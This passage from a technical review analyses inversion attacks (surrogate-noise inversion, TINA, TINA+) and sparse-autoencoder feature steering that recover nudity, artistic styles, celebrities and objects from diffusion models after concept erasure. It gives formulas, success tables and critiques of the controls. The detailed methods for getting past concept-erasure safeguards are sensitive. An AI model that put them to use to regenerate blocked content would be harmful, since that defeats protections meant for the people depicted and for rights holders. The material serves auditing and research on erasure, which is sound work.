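If an eraser left the empty-prompt predictions unchanged, surrogate noise would lead to the same pictures as before. UCE's surrogate and white-box rates differ by only four pictures in 1,500 overall, and by at most 1.4 percentage points in any class. This is good evidence that UCE barely changed how the model draws these objects without text. It also fits UCE's design, which edits only the matrices that process the prompt.

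ESD's rate fell from 92.9% to 57.3%. The drop was largest for trucks (from 90.7% to 30.0%) and deer (from 94.7% to 34.0%), and much smaller for frogs and automobiles. Noise from the original model works only as far as the erased model still processes it similarly, so ESD's lower rate suggests that it changed unconditional behaviour more than UCE did. Receler's rate of 79.0% falls between those of ESD and UCE, and its added modules do run when the prompt is empty. This reading is an inference from the rates, because Weng and colleagues did not compare the models' empty-prompt predictions directly.

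Weng and colleagues also prepared noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave it to the erased versions of 1.4, with an empty prompt. The rate fell from 95.2% to 78.1% for UCE, but rose from 57.3% to 89.9% for ESD and from 79.0% to 90.5% for Receler. This suggests that similarity between the two models is not all that matters. If it were, the noise from 1.5 should have worked worse for every eraser.

Weng and colleagues suggest that the mismatch produces latents outside the regions where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. They say the rates are consistently higher than with noise from the matching model. This is wrong for UCE, but the exception may support their explanation. ESD and Receler train on latents, so they could have learned to suppress a concept mainly around the latents used in training. UCE's edit uses no images and would have no such regions. If this explanation is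 right, ESD did change unconditional generation, but so locally that slightly different noise avoids the change. Running the unerased version 1.4 on the same noise from 1.5 would show how much of UCE's drop comes from the change of model alone.

Tests with surrogate noise don't establish whether an erased model retains the concept, either. Weng and colleagues write that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". As with the half-finished latents in Lu and colleagues' completion probe, a faint layout of a dog in the noise might be enough for a model that can draw animals in general to produce a dog. Both studies also start with a picture of the concept and check whether the model reproduces it. Neither measures whether an attacker could use the recovered noise to make new pictures of the concept, which would usually be a more serious failure than copying one the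 attacker already has.

The surrogate attack needs less access because an attacker can prepare the noise on the original Stable Diffusion, but the attacker still needs a way to feed that noise to the erased model. A website's editing tool that inverts uploaded pictures would run the inversion on the site's own erased model, giving customers the effect of the white-box setting without showing them the weights. *Whispers in the Noise* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering erased objects from models treated with UCE, RECE and another eraser, SPEED, without access to the erased models' weights, gradients or internal representations.

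## TINA: regenerating erased concepts with an empty prompt

Weng and colleagues recovered erased objects most often when the prompt was empty. Xiang and colleagues built an attack that uses an empty prompt, TINA (Text-free INversion Attack), and presented it at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026. They hypothesize that "a deterministic generative pathway for an erased concept persists within the model" after an eraser has cut the link between text and image.

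The pathway is a trajectory that ends in a picture of the concept. TINA looks for one much as Weng and colleagues did with white-box access, by having the erased model invert such a picture and then regenerate it, with an empty prompt both times. If a classifier detects a church in the result, for example, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the model still has visual knowledge of churches.

This hypothesis is easier to satisfy than the one Rusanovsky and colleagues tested. They asked whether some reasonably likely starting noise leads to the concept, whereas TINA needs only a starting noise that leads to it, however unlikely.

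### Why the usual inversions fall short

Inverting a picture of a church with the prompt "church" works poorly on an erased model, because the eraser has changed the model's predictions for that prompt. ESD, for example, trains the model so that its predictions for "church" point away from churches, so both the inversion and the generation use predictions that suit some other picture. When Xiang and colleagues inverted pictures of tench with the concept's prompt on an ESD model, the classifier found a tench in only 30% of the regenerated pictures.

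They take this drop as a sign that the erasure resists the prompt, but part of it may have nothing to do with erasure. They generate with a guidance weight of 7.5. If they inverted without guidance, the inversion and generation paths would differ even in an unerased model, and they don't report testing one. The concept's prompt also doesn't always block inversion. Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted with captions too, using a more accurate method, and a classifier found tench in 76–78% of the copies their erased models produced.

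An empty prompt avoids the altered predictions, but standard DDIM inversion still drifts as its approximation errors build up. In Xiang and colleagues' examples, the regenerated Van Gogh pictures kept their composition but lost much of the brushwork. The journal version of the paper shows that this drift also occurs in the unerased model, so erasure doesn't cause it.

Xiang and colleagues blame the missing text, which they say normally guides the predictions, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) studied inversion in several models, including some that take no text. In smooth parts of a picture, such as plain sky, most of the error arose in the first tenth of the inversion steps. Starting inversion from the clean latent seems to be difficult whatever the prompt.

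Plain inversion with an empty prompt can also work well. Weng and colleagues used it to recover everyday objects from erased models more than 90% of the time. Their detector only had to find a fairly broad category, such as a dog, while TINA's classifier has to pick "tench" out of a thousand labels. The classifier may therefore miss a blurred copy that the detector would accept.

### Making each step consistent

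TINA corrects the drift by going back to the exact DDIM relation between neighbouring latents:

z_t = C1 · z_{t−1} + C2 · ε(z_t)

C1 and C2 are the two coefficients in the earlier inversion formula, and z_{t−1} is the less noisy latent, which the program already has. Because z_t appears on both sides, the program can't compute it directly, but a guess is easy to check. If putting the guess into the right side gives the same value back, the guess is a fixed point.

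In the earlier toy example, C1 was 0.75, C2 was 0.35 and z_{t−1} was 1.1. The correct latent was 1.0, where the network predicted 0.5. At 1.1, it predicted 0.6. Suppose its prediction rises evenly between those points. Standard inversion gives 1.035. Putting 1.035 into the right side gives 0.825 + 0.35 × 0.535, or about 1.012 instead of 1.035, so the guess fails. The correct value passes because 0.825 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1.0.

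At each inversion step, TINA starts from the standard estimate and adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the relation. This makes the copies accurate because the relation is the generation step rearranged. If z_t satisfies it exactly, one DDIM step from z_t leads back to z_{t−1}, so if every latent satisfies it, generation retraces the whole trajectory and ends at the original picture's clean latent.

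In practice, the match is only approximate. *EasyInv* (2024), which describes a rival method, states that repeated refinement doesn't guarantee the exact relation at every step, and that the accumulated errors sometimes produce worse results than standard inversion. The relation also comes from DDIM, but Xiang and colleagues' settings specify a linear multistep sampler for generation, which combines predictions from several steps.

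The correction is older than TINA, although Xiang and colleagues call it their "key innovation". *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) already treats DDIM inversion as an equation with the unknown on both sides, and mentions fixed-point iteration and gradient descent as ways to solve such equations. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) gives the same relation with a text condition. TINA's contribution is to use this correction, with an empty prompt, to test erased models.

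Xiang and colleagues also call the result the "true initial noise", but tests by Zeng and colleagues make this doubtful. When Zeng's team blended a picture's true starting noise with the noise that fixed-point methods recovered, the blends produced poor images.

A larger problem with the hypothesis is that the fixed-point relation is not specific to churches or to trained networks. With very small steps, DDIM approximates a smooth differential equation, which a program can in principle run backwards from any endpoint. A path to a picture of a church may therefore exist even in a network that has learned nothing about churches. Finding such a path is evidence of residual knowledge only if the same search fails, or does much worse, on networks without that knowledge.

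### Pictures, models and classifiers

Xiang and colleagues attacked twelve erasers, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested each eraser only on the tasks it was meant for, which gave eight erasers for nudity, eight for Van Gogh's style and five for tench. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the target pictures from the prompts used in *To Generate or Not?*, which has 142 prompts for nudity and 50 each for Van Gogh and tench.

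This choice of pictures favours the attack. The model generated every target before the concept was erased, so the targets lie within the range of images that this family of models produces easily. Photographs or scanned paintings would be a harder test. *To Generate or Not?* checked whether the source of the target matters for UnlearnDiffAtk, which also uses a target picture. Targets generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well as those from 1.4 (34% against 32% for Van Gogh, and 60% in both cases for churches). Xiang and colleagues report no similar check for TINA.

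The comparison with text attacks is also uneven. UnlearnDiffAtk adds three to five word fragments to a prompt, while TINA sets all 16,384 numbers of the starting noise, computing them from the picture it is meant to reproduce. CCE, the learned-embedding attack, must produce new Van Gogh paintings from a single embedding learned from six examples. According to Xiang and colleagues, it mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself, so its low scores for his style are partly due to an embedding that captured his appearance more than his style.

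Other choices lower TINA's scores. The figures for UnlearnDiffAtk match those that *To Generate or Not?* reports under its stricter rule, which requires the classifier to rank Van Gogh first. If TINA's pictures were judged by the same rule, some recognisable imitations probably counted as failures.

### How often the concepts came back

The table gives TINA's attack success rates in per cent. A dash means that Xiang and colleagues did not test that combination.

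| Eraser | Nudity | Van Gogh | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 82.39 | 70 | 70 |
| FMN | 97.89 | 72 | – |
| UCE | 82.39 | – | – |
| AC | – | 74 | – |
| MACE | 92.96 | 72 | – |
| SPM | – | 80 | – |
| RECE | 80.28 | 74 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 78.87 | 70 | – |
| SalUn | 71.13 | – | 72 |
| EraseDiff | – | – | 68 |
| Scissorhands | – | – | 78 |
| STEREO | 80.99 | 44 | 72 |

TINA outperforms text attacks by the most on the erasure methods that best resist those attacks. No text attack in the study regenerated tench more than 6% of the time after Scissorhands had erased it, or more than 2% of the time after STEREO had. When SalUn had erased nudity, the best text attack succeeded 15.49% of the time.

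Elsewhere, TINA's advantage is small or absent. On nudity, it beat CCE by only three pictures out of 142 against AdvUnlearn and tied with three text attacks against FMN. On Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk did better than TINA against AC (77% to 74%) and SPM (88% to 80%), although the paper's appendix says TINA "consistently achieves the highest" rate. The 77% is odd because it would mean 38.5 successes out of 50. The true gap for AC is probably one or two pictures.

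To interpret these rates, we need to know how often the classifiers recognise the concept in the original target pictures. If the style classifier recognises the style in only 75% of the unerased model's Van Goghs, TINA's 74% is almost complete recovery. If it recognises the style in all of them, about a quarter of the copies have lost it. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives this figure. *To Generate or Not?* says that the unerased model could draw the objects from its prompts, but gives no rate either.

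Two other results suggest that the ceiling is well below 100% for some concepts. In Rusanovsky and colleagues' test, the unerased model's copies counted as tench 78% of the time and as Van Gogh 88%. Their pictures may differ from TINA's, but the tench figure is the same as TINA's best.

The AdvUnlearn result is a second clue. AdvUnlearn's standard version changes only the text encoder. If Xiang and colleagues tested that version, they attacked the original denoising network, and only the vectors for the empty prompt could differ. TINA should then have recovered Van Gogh's style about as often as it would from an unerased model. It recovered the style 70% of the time, compared with 70% to 74% for five other erasers, a difference of at most two pictures. For this style, then, TINA works about as well on models whose denoising network was changed by an eraser as on one whose network was probably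 never changed.

The same reasoning doesn't work for nudity. AdvUnlearn scored 78.87%, well below MACE and FMN, although it should have kept the most of the concept. Perhaps its encoder alters the empty prompt's vectors enough to make inversion harder. Whatever the reason, a lower score in this test doesn't reliably mean that the denoising network has lost more of the concept.

The clearest sign of resistance is STEREO's result for Van Gogh, where only 22 of 50 pictures passed, compared with 35 or more for every other eraser. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's adversarial training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style, and that a style is more spread out in the weights than an object. The second explanation isn't enough on its own, because the other seven erasers removed the same style.

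It's also possible that the inversion was less accurate on STEREO's model. The failed copies kept the composition but lost the brushwork, as also happens when plain inversion with an empty prompt fails. Reporting how closely each latent satisfied the fixed-point relation would help distinguish a poor inversion from a missing style.

More accurate inversion raises the attack's success rate. On the ESD model with tench erased, TINA succeeded 46% of the time with too few corrections and 70% with the full number. EasyInv, run with an empty prompt, succeeded 24% of the time on the same model and at most 34% on the other four erasers. The ESD model was the same in all three runs, so a failed attack may mean only that the inversion was poor. A published success rate therefore depends on both the accuracy of the inversion and what the eraser left in the model.

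Xiang and colleagues also tested TINA on PixArt, an image model built on a different type of network, the transformer. They erased parachutes with ESD and recovered recognisable ones. They chose parachutes because PixArt could not generate tench even before erasure. They could have used tench as a control, but did not. If TINA had reproduced pictures of tench on PixArt, its successes on Stable Diffusion would be much weaker evidence that the model had retained the erased concepts. The control would be imperfect, since PixArt might have learned what a tench looks like without connecting it to the name.

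### What the clustered activations can show

In the last part of the paper, Xiang and colleagues studied the erased models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. They collected 50 recovered noises for each of four erased objects: tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. They fed the noises to the denoising network with an empty prompt and recorded the activations in its middle block. They then plotted them with t-SNE, a method that draws points with many dimensions on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together.

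The four objects were mixed together on the map of the noises but formed four separate clusters on the map of the activations. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the noises are "indistinguishable from random noise" and that the clusters confirm the erased knowledge persists.

A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of 200 points is not enough to support the first conclusion, because a pattern spread thinly over 16,384 numbers can easily disappear in it. Staniszewski and colleagues looked for such patterns directly and found them. In SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, the strongest correlations within small patches averaged 0.155 for noise from DDIM inversion, compared with 0.036 for random noise. The noise from inversion also varied less where the original picture was smooth, and in some models it showed the outline of the object. They did not test TINA, but they found that earlier methods designed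 to make inversion more accurate had not removed these patterns.

So the noises may carry simple information about their pictures. Parachutes usually appear against a large area of sky, while a street scene with a garbage truck has much more texture. A network that responds differently to smooth and textured areas could separate the two groups of noises even if it had no representation of a parachute. TINA computes every noise from a picture of the concept, so we should expect some difference between the groups even if the eraser worked.

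Another weakness of the design is that the four groups differ in network as well as in object. Each object's noises came from the ESD model with that object erased, and in the journal version, Xiang and colleagues specify that they also fed each set of noises back to that same model. Four networks with different weights might produce four clusters even if they all received the same random noise.

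Feeding all 200 noises to a single model would remove that confusion, and feeding ordinary random noise to the four models would show how much of the clustering comes from their weights. Using an untrained network would show how much of the separation occurs without learned knowledge. The conference paper includes none of these comparisons. The journal version describes the clusters more cautiously, as "consistent with" residual knowledge. It also tests TINA's reconstructions on an untrained network, but not the clusters.

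## What an untrained network shows about inversion attacks

When TINA produces a copy of a church, Xiang and colleagues take it as a sign that the erased model still contains information about what churches look like. In the journal version of their paper, released in August 2026, they tested this by running the same attack on an untrained network, which has learned no concepts. The attack often succeeded anyway. They then changed it so that it would fail on such a network, and called the new version TINA+.

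### Copies from random weights

As a control, Xiang and colleagues gave the denoising network random weights. The encoder and decoder evidently kept their training, since a random decoder could not turn any latent into a recognisable image. The targets were 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of one celebrity. A copy of a Van Gogh-style picture counted as a success if the usual style classifier recognised the style, and a copy of a celebrity picture counted if a face detector's top prediction was that person.

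The table also gives DreamSim, a distance between the copy and its target that follows human judgements of similarity. A lower value means a closer copy.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh recognised, % | Van Gogh, DreamSim | Celebrity recognised, % | Celebrity, DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48 | 0.212 | 86 | 0.164 |
| TINA | 60 | 0.181 | 88 | 0.140 |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28 | 0.270 | 60 | 0.256 |
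| TINA+ | 0 | 0.493 | 0 | 0.625 |

In the conference paper, TINA recovered Van Gogh's style from STEREO's model in 22 of 50 cases and from ESD's model in 35. It also recovered the style in 30 cases from an untrained network, which can't have learned it. TINA's success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has retained the style.

The celebrity rates may be higher because Xiang and colleagues kept only pictures that the face detector had already matched to the right person. The style classifier, by contrast, may have missed some of the original Van Goghs.

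### Copying without knowing

A network doesn't have to know anything about a picture to take part in copying it. Suppose it predicts zero noise whatever latent it receives. The second term of the DDIM inversion formula then disappears, and each inversion step only rescales the latent:

z_t = √(a_t/a_s) · z_s

Over the whole inversion, the intermediate values of a cancel. Since a_0 is 1, what remains is

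z_T = √a_T · z_0

So the "noise" is the picture's own latent, z_0, multiplied by √a_T. To generate, DDIM divides by √a_T and gets z_0 back exactly. The fixed-point relation that TINA enforces also holds exactly at every step, so TINA's correction changes nothing.

Predicting zero is an extreme case, but any constant prediction has the same effect. If the network always predicts the same array b, inversion gives

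z_T = √a_T · z_0 + √(1 − a_T) · b

and generation subtracts the same b again. Standard inversion goes wrong because it uses the prediction for a neighbouring latent, which does no harm if the predictions for neighbouring latents are alike. A trained network has to respond closely to the noise in its input, because that is its job. A random network doesn't, and this may be why even standard inversion copies pictures so well on it.

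The survey *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024) says that, in theory, DDIM inversion is guaranteed to reconstruct an image perfectly given enough steps. It concludes that the recovered noise contains all the features of the source image. That may well be right, but then a good copy doesn't show that the network also contains those features, because the noise already does.

### Measuring the collapse

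A faint copy of a picture is much shorter, as a vector, than real noise. Xiang and colleagues call the squared length of a latent, ‖z_t‖², its energy, and work out what it should be if the latent came from the training formula, which mixes the clean latent z_0 with random noise ε. The noise has D independent entries, each with an average square of 1, and on average it doesn't overlap with the picture. The expected energy is therefore

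m_t = a_t ‖z_0‖² + (1 − a_t) D

The actual energy varies around this value, partly because some draws of noise are longer than others and partly because a draw can overlap with the picture by chance. Its variance is

v_t = 2(1 − a_t)² D + 4a_t(1 − a_t) ‖z_0‖²

The energy score is the distance from the expected energy in standard deviations:

r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t

Stable Diffusion's latents have D = 16,384 dimensions, and its usual noise schedule ends at a_T ≈ 0.0047. Suppose a picture's clean latent has an energy of 12,000. The network that always predicts zero would reduce this to 0.0047 × 12,000, or about 56. The expected energy under diffusion is about 16,363, with a standard deviation of about 181, so the score is (56 − 16,363) / 181, or about −90.

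Xiang and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in the random network. The energy score became extremely negative, and the energy moved away from the level of pure noise when it should have moved towards it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nothing erased, the score stayed moderate.

### What TINA+ adds

TINA+ keeps TINA's fixed-point loss and adds a penalty for low energy:

L_energy = max(0, −r_t − 10)²

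The penalty is zero unless the energy falls more than ten standard deviations below the value expected under diffusion. It applies only to low energy because normal inversions can also stray from the expected value, while the failure on the random network was a large deficit.

The two losses conflict on the network that always predicts zero. The fixed-point loss is smallest if the latent shrinks at every step, while the penalty is smallest if the latent stays long. If the penalty were fully satisfied at the last step of the example above, the latent would have an energy of at least 14,555 and be about 16 times as long as the faint copy. Generation would then return the picture's latent at 16 times its proper strength, far too strong for the decoder to turn into a sensible picture. The losses do not conflict in this way on a trained network whose path already has enough energy. On the unerased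 Stable Diffusion, the energy followed almost the same course with or without the penalty.

TINA+ also begins differently. It skips the first tenth of the inversion and adds random noise to the clean latent to reach that point directly. Staniszewski and colleagues had already used this fix for the errors that arise in the first inversion steps. Xiang and colleagues adopt it to make the inversion more stable, but it also makes copying harder for a network that can't remove noise. If a_t is 0.9 where the inversion starts, the network that predicts zero returns

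z_0 + √(0.1/0.9) · ε

which is the picture's latent with noise of strength 0.33 still in it. A trained network would remove most of that noise.

The noisy start reduced the random network's successes but left many of them, as the third row of the table shows. Both rates fell to zero only when the energy penalty was added as well.

A tester could instead leave TINA unchanged and discard any result with a very low energy score. Xiang and colleagues object that this would still leave a recognisable false picture, whereas the penalty makes the failure visible. The scores would still be useful in an audit, because they would show how often the penalty took effect on each erased model.

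### TINA+ on erased models

The table gives TINA+'s success rates in per cent, with 50 target pictures for each concept. A dash means Xiang and colleagues did not report that combination.

| Eraser | Churches | Garbage trucks | Parachutes | Tench | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 92 | 90 | 94 | 82 | 70 |
| SPM | 90 | 86 | 92 | 78 | 74 |
| ESD | 90 | 74 | 84 | 64 | 60 |
| EraseDiff | 94 | 76 | 90 | 78 | – |
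| SalUn | 90 | 78 | 90 | 72 | – |
| Scissorhands | 90 | 84 | 90 | 80 | – |
| AC | – | – | – | – | 72 |
| MACE | – | – | – | – | 72 |
| RECE | – | – | – | – | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92 | 80 | 88 | 80 | 68 |
| STEREO | 78 | 66 | 80 | 66 | 46 |
| Average | 89.5 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 75.0 | 66.8 |

TINA+ copied Van Goghs from the erased models about as often as TINA did. The rates changed by two points or less for six of the eight erasers, and the largest drop was from 70% to 60%, for ESD. If TINA had succeeded only by letting the energy collapse, TINA+ should have failed on these models as it did on the random network. The erased models can evidently copy these pictures along paths with roughly normal energy, which the random network could not do in this test. This is the best evidence in either paper that something learned in training survives erasure, but it does not show whether that something is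 specific to the erased concept.

AdvUnlearn gives a rough upper limit on the success of inversion attacks, since its standard version leaves the denoising network unchanged. Most other erasers come within a few points of it, but STEREO is 8 to 22 points lower for all five concepts. So STEREO seems to change how the model draws these concepts without text, though not enough to stop most of the copies.

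TINA+ doesn't beat text attacks on every model. FMN's models were so vulnerable to text attacks that UnlearnDiffAtk did better than TINA+ on all four objects, with success rates of 98% to 100%. TINA+ leads by a much larger margin on well-defended models. In a test on three celebrities, every text attack failed completely against STEREO, while TINA+ recovered the identities in 94%, 64% and 46% of cases.

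Xiang and colleagues also repeated their test on PixArt, the transformer model, after ESD had erased parachutes from it. Ordinary prompts produced no recognisable parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases. The untrained-network control used a U-Net, the type of network in Stable Diffusion, so we can't infer from it how often an untrained transformer would have passed.

### The nudity figures don't share a test set

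TINA+'s results on nudity look even stronger, averaging 91.7% against UnlearnDiffAtk's 57.5%, but the attacks appear to have been tested on different numbers of cases. The percentages for UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D fit 142 cases, the number of prompts that Xiang and colleagues gave for these attacks in the conference paper. TINA+'s 86.44% against ESD and 97.46% against STEREO are not possible with 142 cases, but they fit 102 and 115 successes out of 118. Ring-A-Bell's percentages fit 95 cases.

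The conference paper reports a rate of 80.99% for TINA against STEREO, which is 115 successes out of 142. TINA+ also has 115 successes, but out of 118, so its higher rate comes from the smaller total. If the 118 cases are part of the original 142, leaving out 24 hard ones could explain the whole improvement.

Assuming that TINA+ would have failed on all 24 gives a lower limit on its rate. That limit is 72% against ESD, slightly below UnlearnDiffAtk's 76%, and 77% against AdvUnlearn, still far above UnlearnDiffAtk's 23%. The conclusion about the strongest text defences therefore holds even at the lower limit, but TINA+ might not be the best attack on every eraser.

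### Normal energy is not enough

The control covers two concepts with 50 pictures each, and zero successes out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of several per cent. Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty after seeing inversion fail on a random network and then tested it on a random network, so the test shows that the penalty fixes the problem they found but doesn't rule out others.

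Energy is a single number for the whole latent. A latent in which every entry is 1 has an energy of exactly 16,384 and looks nothing like noise. *TF-ICON* (2023), which describes an image-editing method, sets a stricter standard, under which noise suitable for editing should look Gaussian with zero mean and unit variance. A latent full of ones fails it because its mean is 1.

The network that always predicts the same array b shows the weakness more directly. Let b be one fixed draw of random noise. Each latent on the inversion path is then √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · b, which is what the training formula would produce with that draw. The energy is normal at every step and the copy is perfect, even though the network ignores its input. TINA+'s noisy start would spoil the copy somewhat, because this network can't remove the added noise. But a network could learn the general skill of removing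 a little noise from a picture without training on any pictures of churches.

A stronger control would therefore use a competent model that had learned to draw many things but not the concept in question. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) came close to running one in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, although they weren't studying erasure. They took a diffusion model trained only on pictures of dogs' faces and used it to invert and regenerate other kinds of pictures. The model reproduced churches and bedrooms about as accurately as dogs, with mean absolute errors of 0.074 for churches, 0.072 for bedrooms and 0.073 for dogs. It reproduced galaxies slightly more accurately, with an error of 0.067.

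We can also estimate the energy (squared length) of the recovered noises from the measured distances between them. When two noises have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles, the energy of each is about half the squared distance between them. The average distances were 607.4 for dogs and 609.9 for churches, which gives energies of about 184,000 and 186,000. Both are below the 196,608 expected for pure noise of that size, though the church noises are slightly closer. A minimum energy limit that accepted the average dog noise would therefore also accept the average church noise.

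This comparison is limited because the dog model takes no text and works directly on pixels, the inversion was ordinary DDIM, and Zhu and colleagues measured pixel error but did not test whether a classifier recognized a church. TINA+ might do worse on such a model. Still, Zhu and colleagues' result makes it hard to treat a faithful copy with normal energy as proof that a model has learned what the picture shows.

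*One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) reports a similar result for StyleGAN, which belongs to a different family of image generators. A StyleGAN generator trained on human faces reconstructed pictures of churches, cats and bedrooms.

Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest better tests. A linear classifier could tell the dog model's church noises from its dog noises with 99% accuracy, so the noises did differ, though not much in energy. When they added randomness to the sampler, a copied human face gradually became more like a dog, because fresh noise destroys part of the information in the starting noise and the model replaces it with what it has learned. The churches that Lu and colleagues got from erased models by adding noise during generation are therefore in one respect better evidence than an exact copy, although that probe has its own problem because it selects the best of many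 tries.

### Which earlier results the control affects

The white-box results of Weng and colleagues are the most open to doubt because they used standard DDIM inversion with no check on energy. Their rates of over 90% with an empty prompt are impressive only if a model without the concept would score much lower, and the random network's 86% for a celebrity's face makes that doubtful. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) proposes using DDIM inversion to analyse the "memory traces" of unlearned models, and the same caution applies.

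The control shows that a model's ability to copy a picture is not enough to show that it remembers the picture. The control doesn't prove that energy collapsed in any of these experiments, because they used trained networks, and TINA+'s results suggest that such networks can copy pictures without a collapse.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* is easier to check because it reports the negative log-likelihood of the recovered noises, which we can convert into an energy. For churches and ESD, the typical negative log-likelihood is about 23,840, which corresponds to an energy of roughly 17,600, somewhat more than random noise has. The faint copy in the example above would have had a negative log-likelihood of about 15,080. The starting noises had therefore not collapsed, which rules out the zero-prediction failure, at least for typical pictures. However, a competent model without the concept might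 have done just as well.

Surrogate access is less vulnerable because a different network recovers the noise, so the network that generates the picture can't simply undo its own steps. If the network that always predicts zero is given noise recovered by the original Stable Diffusion, it divides that noise by √0.0047, or about 0.069, and returns static nearly 15 times as strong.

Weng and colleagues' surrogate rates with an empty prompt, 95.2% for UCE and 57.3% for ESD, are therefore harder to dismiss than their white-box rates. But they don't show whether the knowledge is specific to the erased concept, since the noise may carry a faint layout of the picture.

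### The attacker already has the picture

All these attacks start with a picture of the erased concept and produce a slightly worse copy of it. They seem an odd threat, because someone who wants a particular painting and already has the file gains nothing by passing it through an erased model.

People also use inversion to edit pictures. After inverting a picture, a user could alter the prompt and get a new picture that still contains the erased concept. TINA+'s success rates don't measure this because they count copies, and a noise that gives a good copy can be useless for editing. For example, the entries of the faint copy from the zero-predicting network have a variance of at most about 0.003, whereas *TF-ICON* requires a variance of 1.

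The editing reply also depends on what else the attacker can use. Anyone with the weights of an erased Stable Diffusion 1.4 can probably download the unerased version and use it to edit pictures. The risk is greater for a company that never released its original model but offers editing with the erased one.

Generating new pictures of an erased concept wouldn't prove that the model had retained it either. Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 example pictures from each unfamiliar domain to find further starting noises, and generated new images in that domain without changing the model's weights. An attacker with enough pictures of a concept might therefore be able to generate new ones even with a model that had never learned it. This would still be a failure of the defence on a service that promised to block the concept.

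The other reply is that auditors can use inversion. An auditor starts with a picture of a church and uses inversion to check a developer's claim to have removed churches from a model. Lu and colleagues search over a model's inputs for a similar purpose, to see whether the right input brings out knowledge that ordinary prompts don't. An auditor gains no new picture this way, but that doesn't matter for checking the claim.

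But an auditor needs to know what score a model without the concept would get, and the evidence is weakest on this point. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), an audit of erased models' internal features, compares its recovery attempts with matched controls. The only such baseline for TINA+ is the random network's score of 0%, which shows that the attack needs a trained denoiser. TINA+ still lacks a baseline from a denoiser trained on nearly everything except churches. Retraining Stable Diffusion for this would be very expensive, but a small model might be enough, as in Pham and colleagues' test with handwritten digits.

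## Evidence from internal features and quick relearning

Every inversion attack starts from a picture of the concept, so a good copy may come more from that picture than from the model. Two other kinds of test don't require the model to reproduce a given picture. One examines the erased model's internal activations, and the other trains the model a little further to see whether the concept returns.

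### Sparse autoencoders

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* takes the first approach, comparing activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after erasure. Its tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few ingredients. In the deeper blocks of the denoising network, the activation at each image location is a vector h of 1,280 numbers. The autoencoder turns h into 5,120 numbers, keeps the 32 largest, sets the rest to zero, and tries to rebuild h from them. Leaving out some rescaling, the formulas are

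z = Top32(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each entry of z is a feature. When a feature is active, it adds its own direction, a column of W_d, to the rebuilt activation. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one recurring pattern, such as fur.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on the original model only, so the erasure could not influence what the features represent. They then ran the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differ in one item, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". Suppose a feature averages 2.0 for the cat prompts and 0.2 for the dog prompts in the original model, but 0.5 and 0.3 in the erased model. The difference has fallen from 1.8 to 0.2, so only 11% of it remains. The researchers looked for features that responded consistently to the concept before erasure and lost most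 of that response afterward, and took the top ten in each of three blocks.

To test whether these features matter, the program adds them back while the erased model generates an image:

h′ = h + α · v

In each block, v combines the directions of the ten features, weighted by their average cat–dog difference in the original model. α sets the strength of v. The program adds the same v at every location and every step. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, and it doesn't need a picture of a cat.

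### How often the concept returned

The study covers six erasers: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure. In this study, UCE, SPEED and SDErasure changed only cross-attention weights. The thirteen concepts are four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations of eraser and concept, 67 had enough test cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model did not. Seven of the eleven excluded combinations involved SPEED, because it often hadn't erased the concept.

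A concept counts as recovered if a detector finds it at least 20 percentage points more often than when the program adds random features of matched size. This happened in 40 of the 67 combinations: 9 of 13 for UCE, 8 of 13 for ESD-x, 5 of 13 for ESD-u, 7 of 12 for MACE, 7 of 10 for SDErasure and 4 of 6 for SPEED. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles and copyrighted content returned in only 14 of 39.

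The total of 40 is generous because it counts a combination as recovered if either of two rules for choosing the three blocks worked. Individually, the rules gave 22 and 37 recoveries. The researchers also reused test scenes while developing the method, and call these results exploratory.

A stricter follow-up tested one combination, cats erased with UCE, on new scenes, with every setting fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features and 21 for the original model. Human raters were more generous, judging that 10 of 20 sampled pictures showed a recognisable cat in the right scene, compared with 1 for random features and 16 for the original model. A pilot on another image model, FLUX.1-schnell, recovered a dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures, but random features did so in 8.

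### Detectable and usable features

A feature is detectable if someone inspecting the activations can tell from it whether the prompt asked for a cat. It is usable if the model's later layers can turn it into a picture of a cat. TINA's activation clusters could show at most that a difference was detectable.

Detecting an erased concept in the denoising network's internal features is weak evidence that the network can still draw it, because these erasers don't change the text encoder. The encoder still produces different vectors for "cat" and "dog", so some difference may reach the denoising network even if it can no longer draw a cat.

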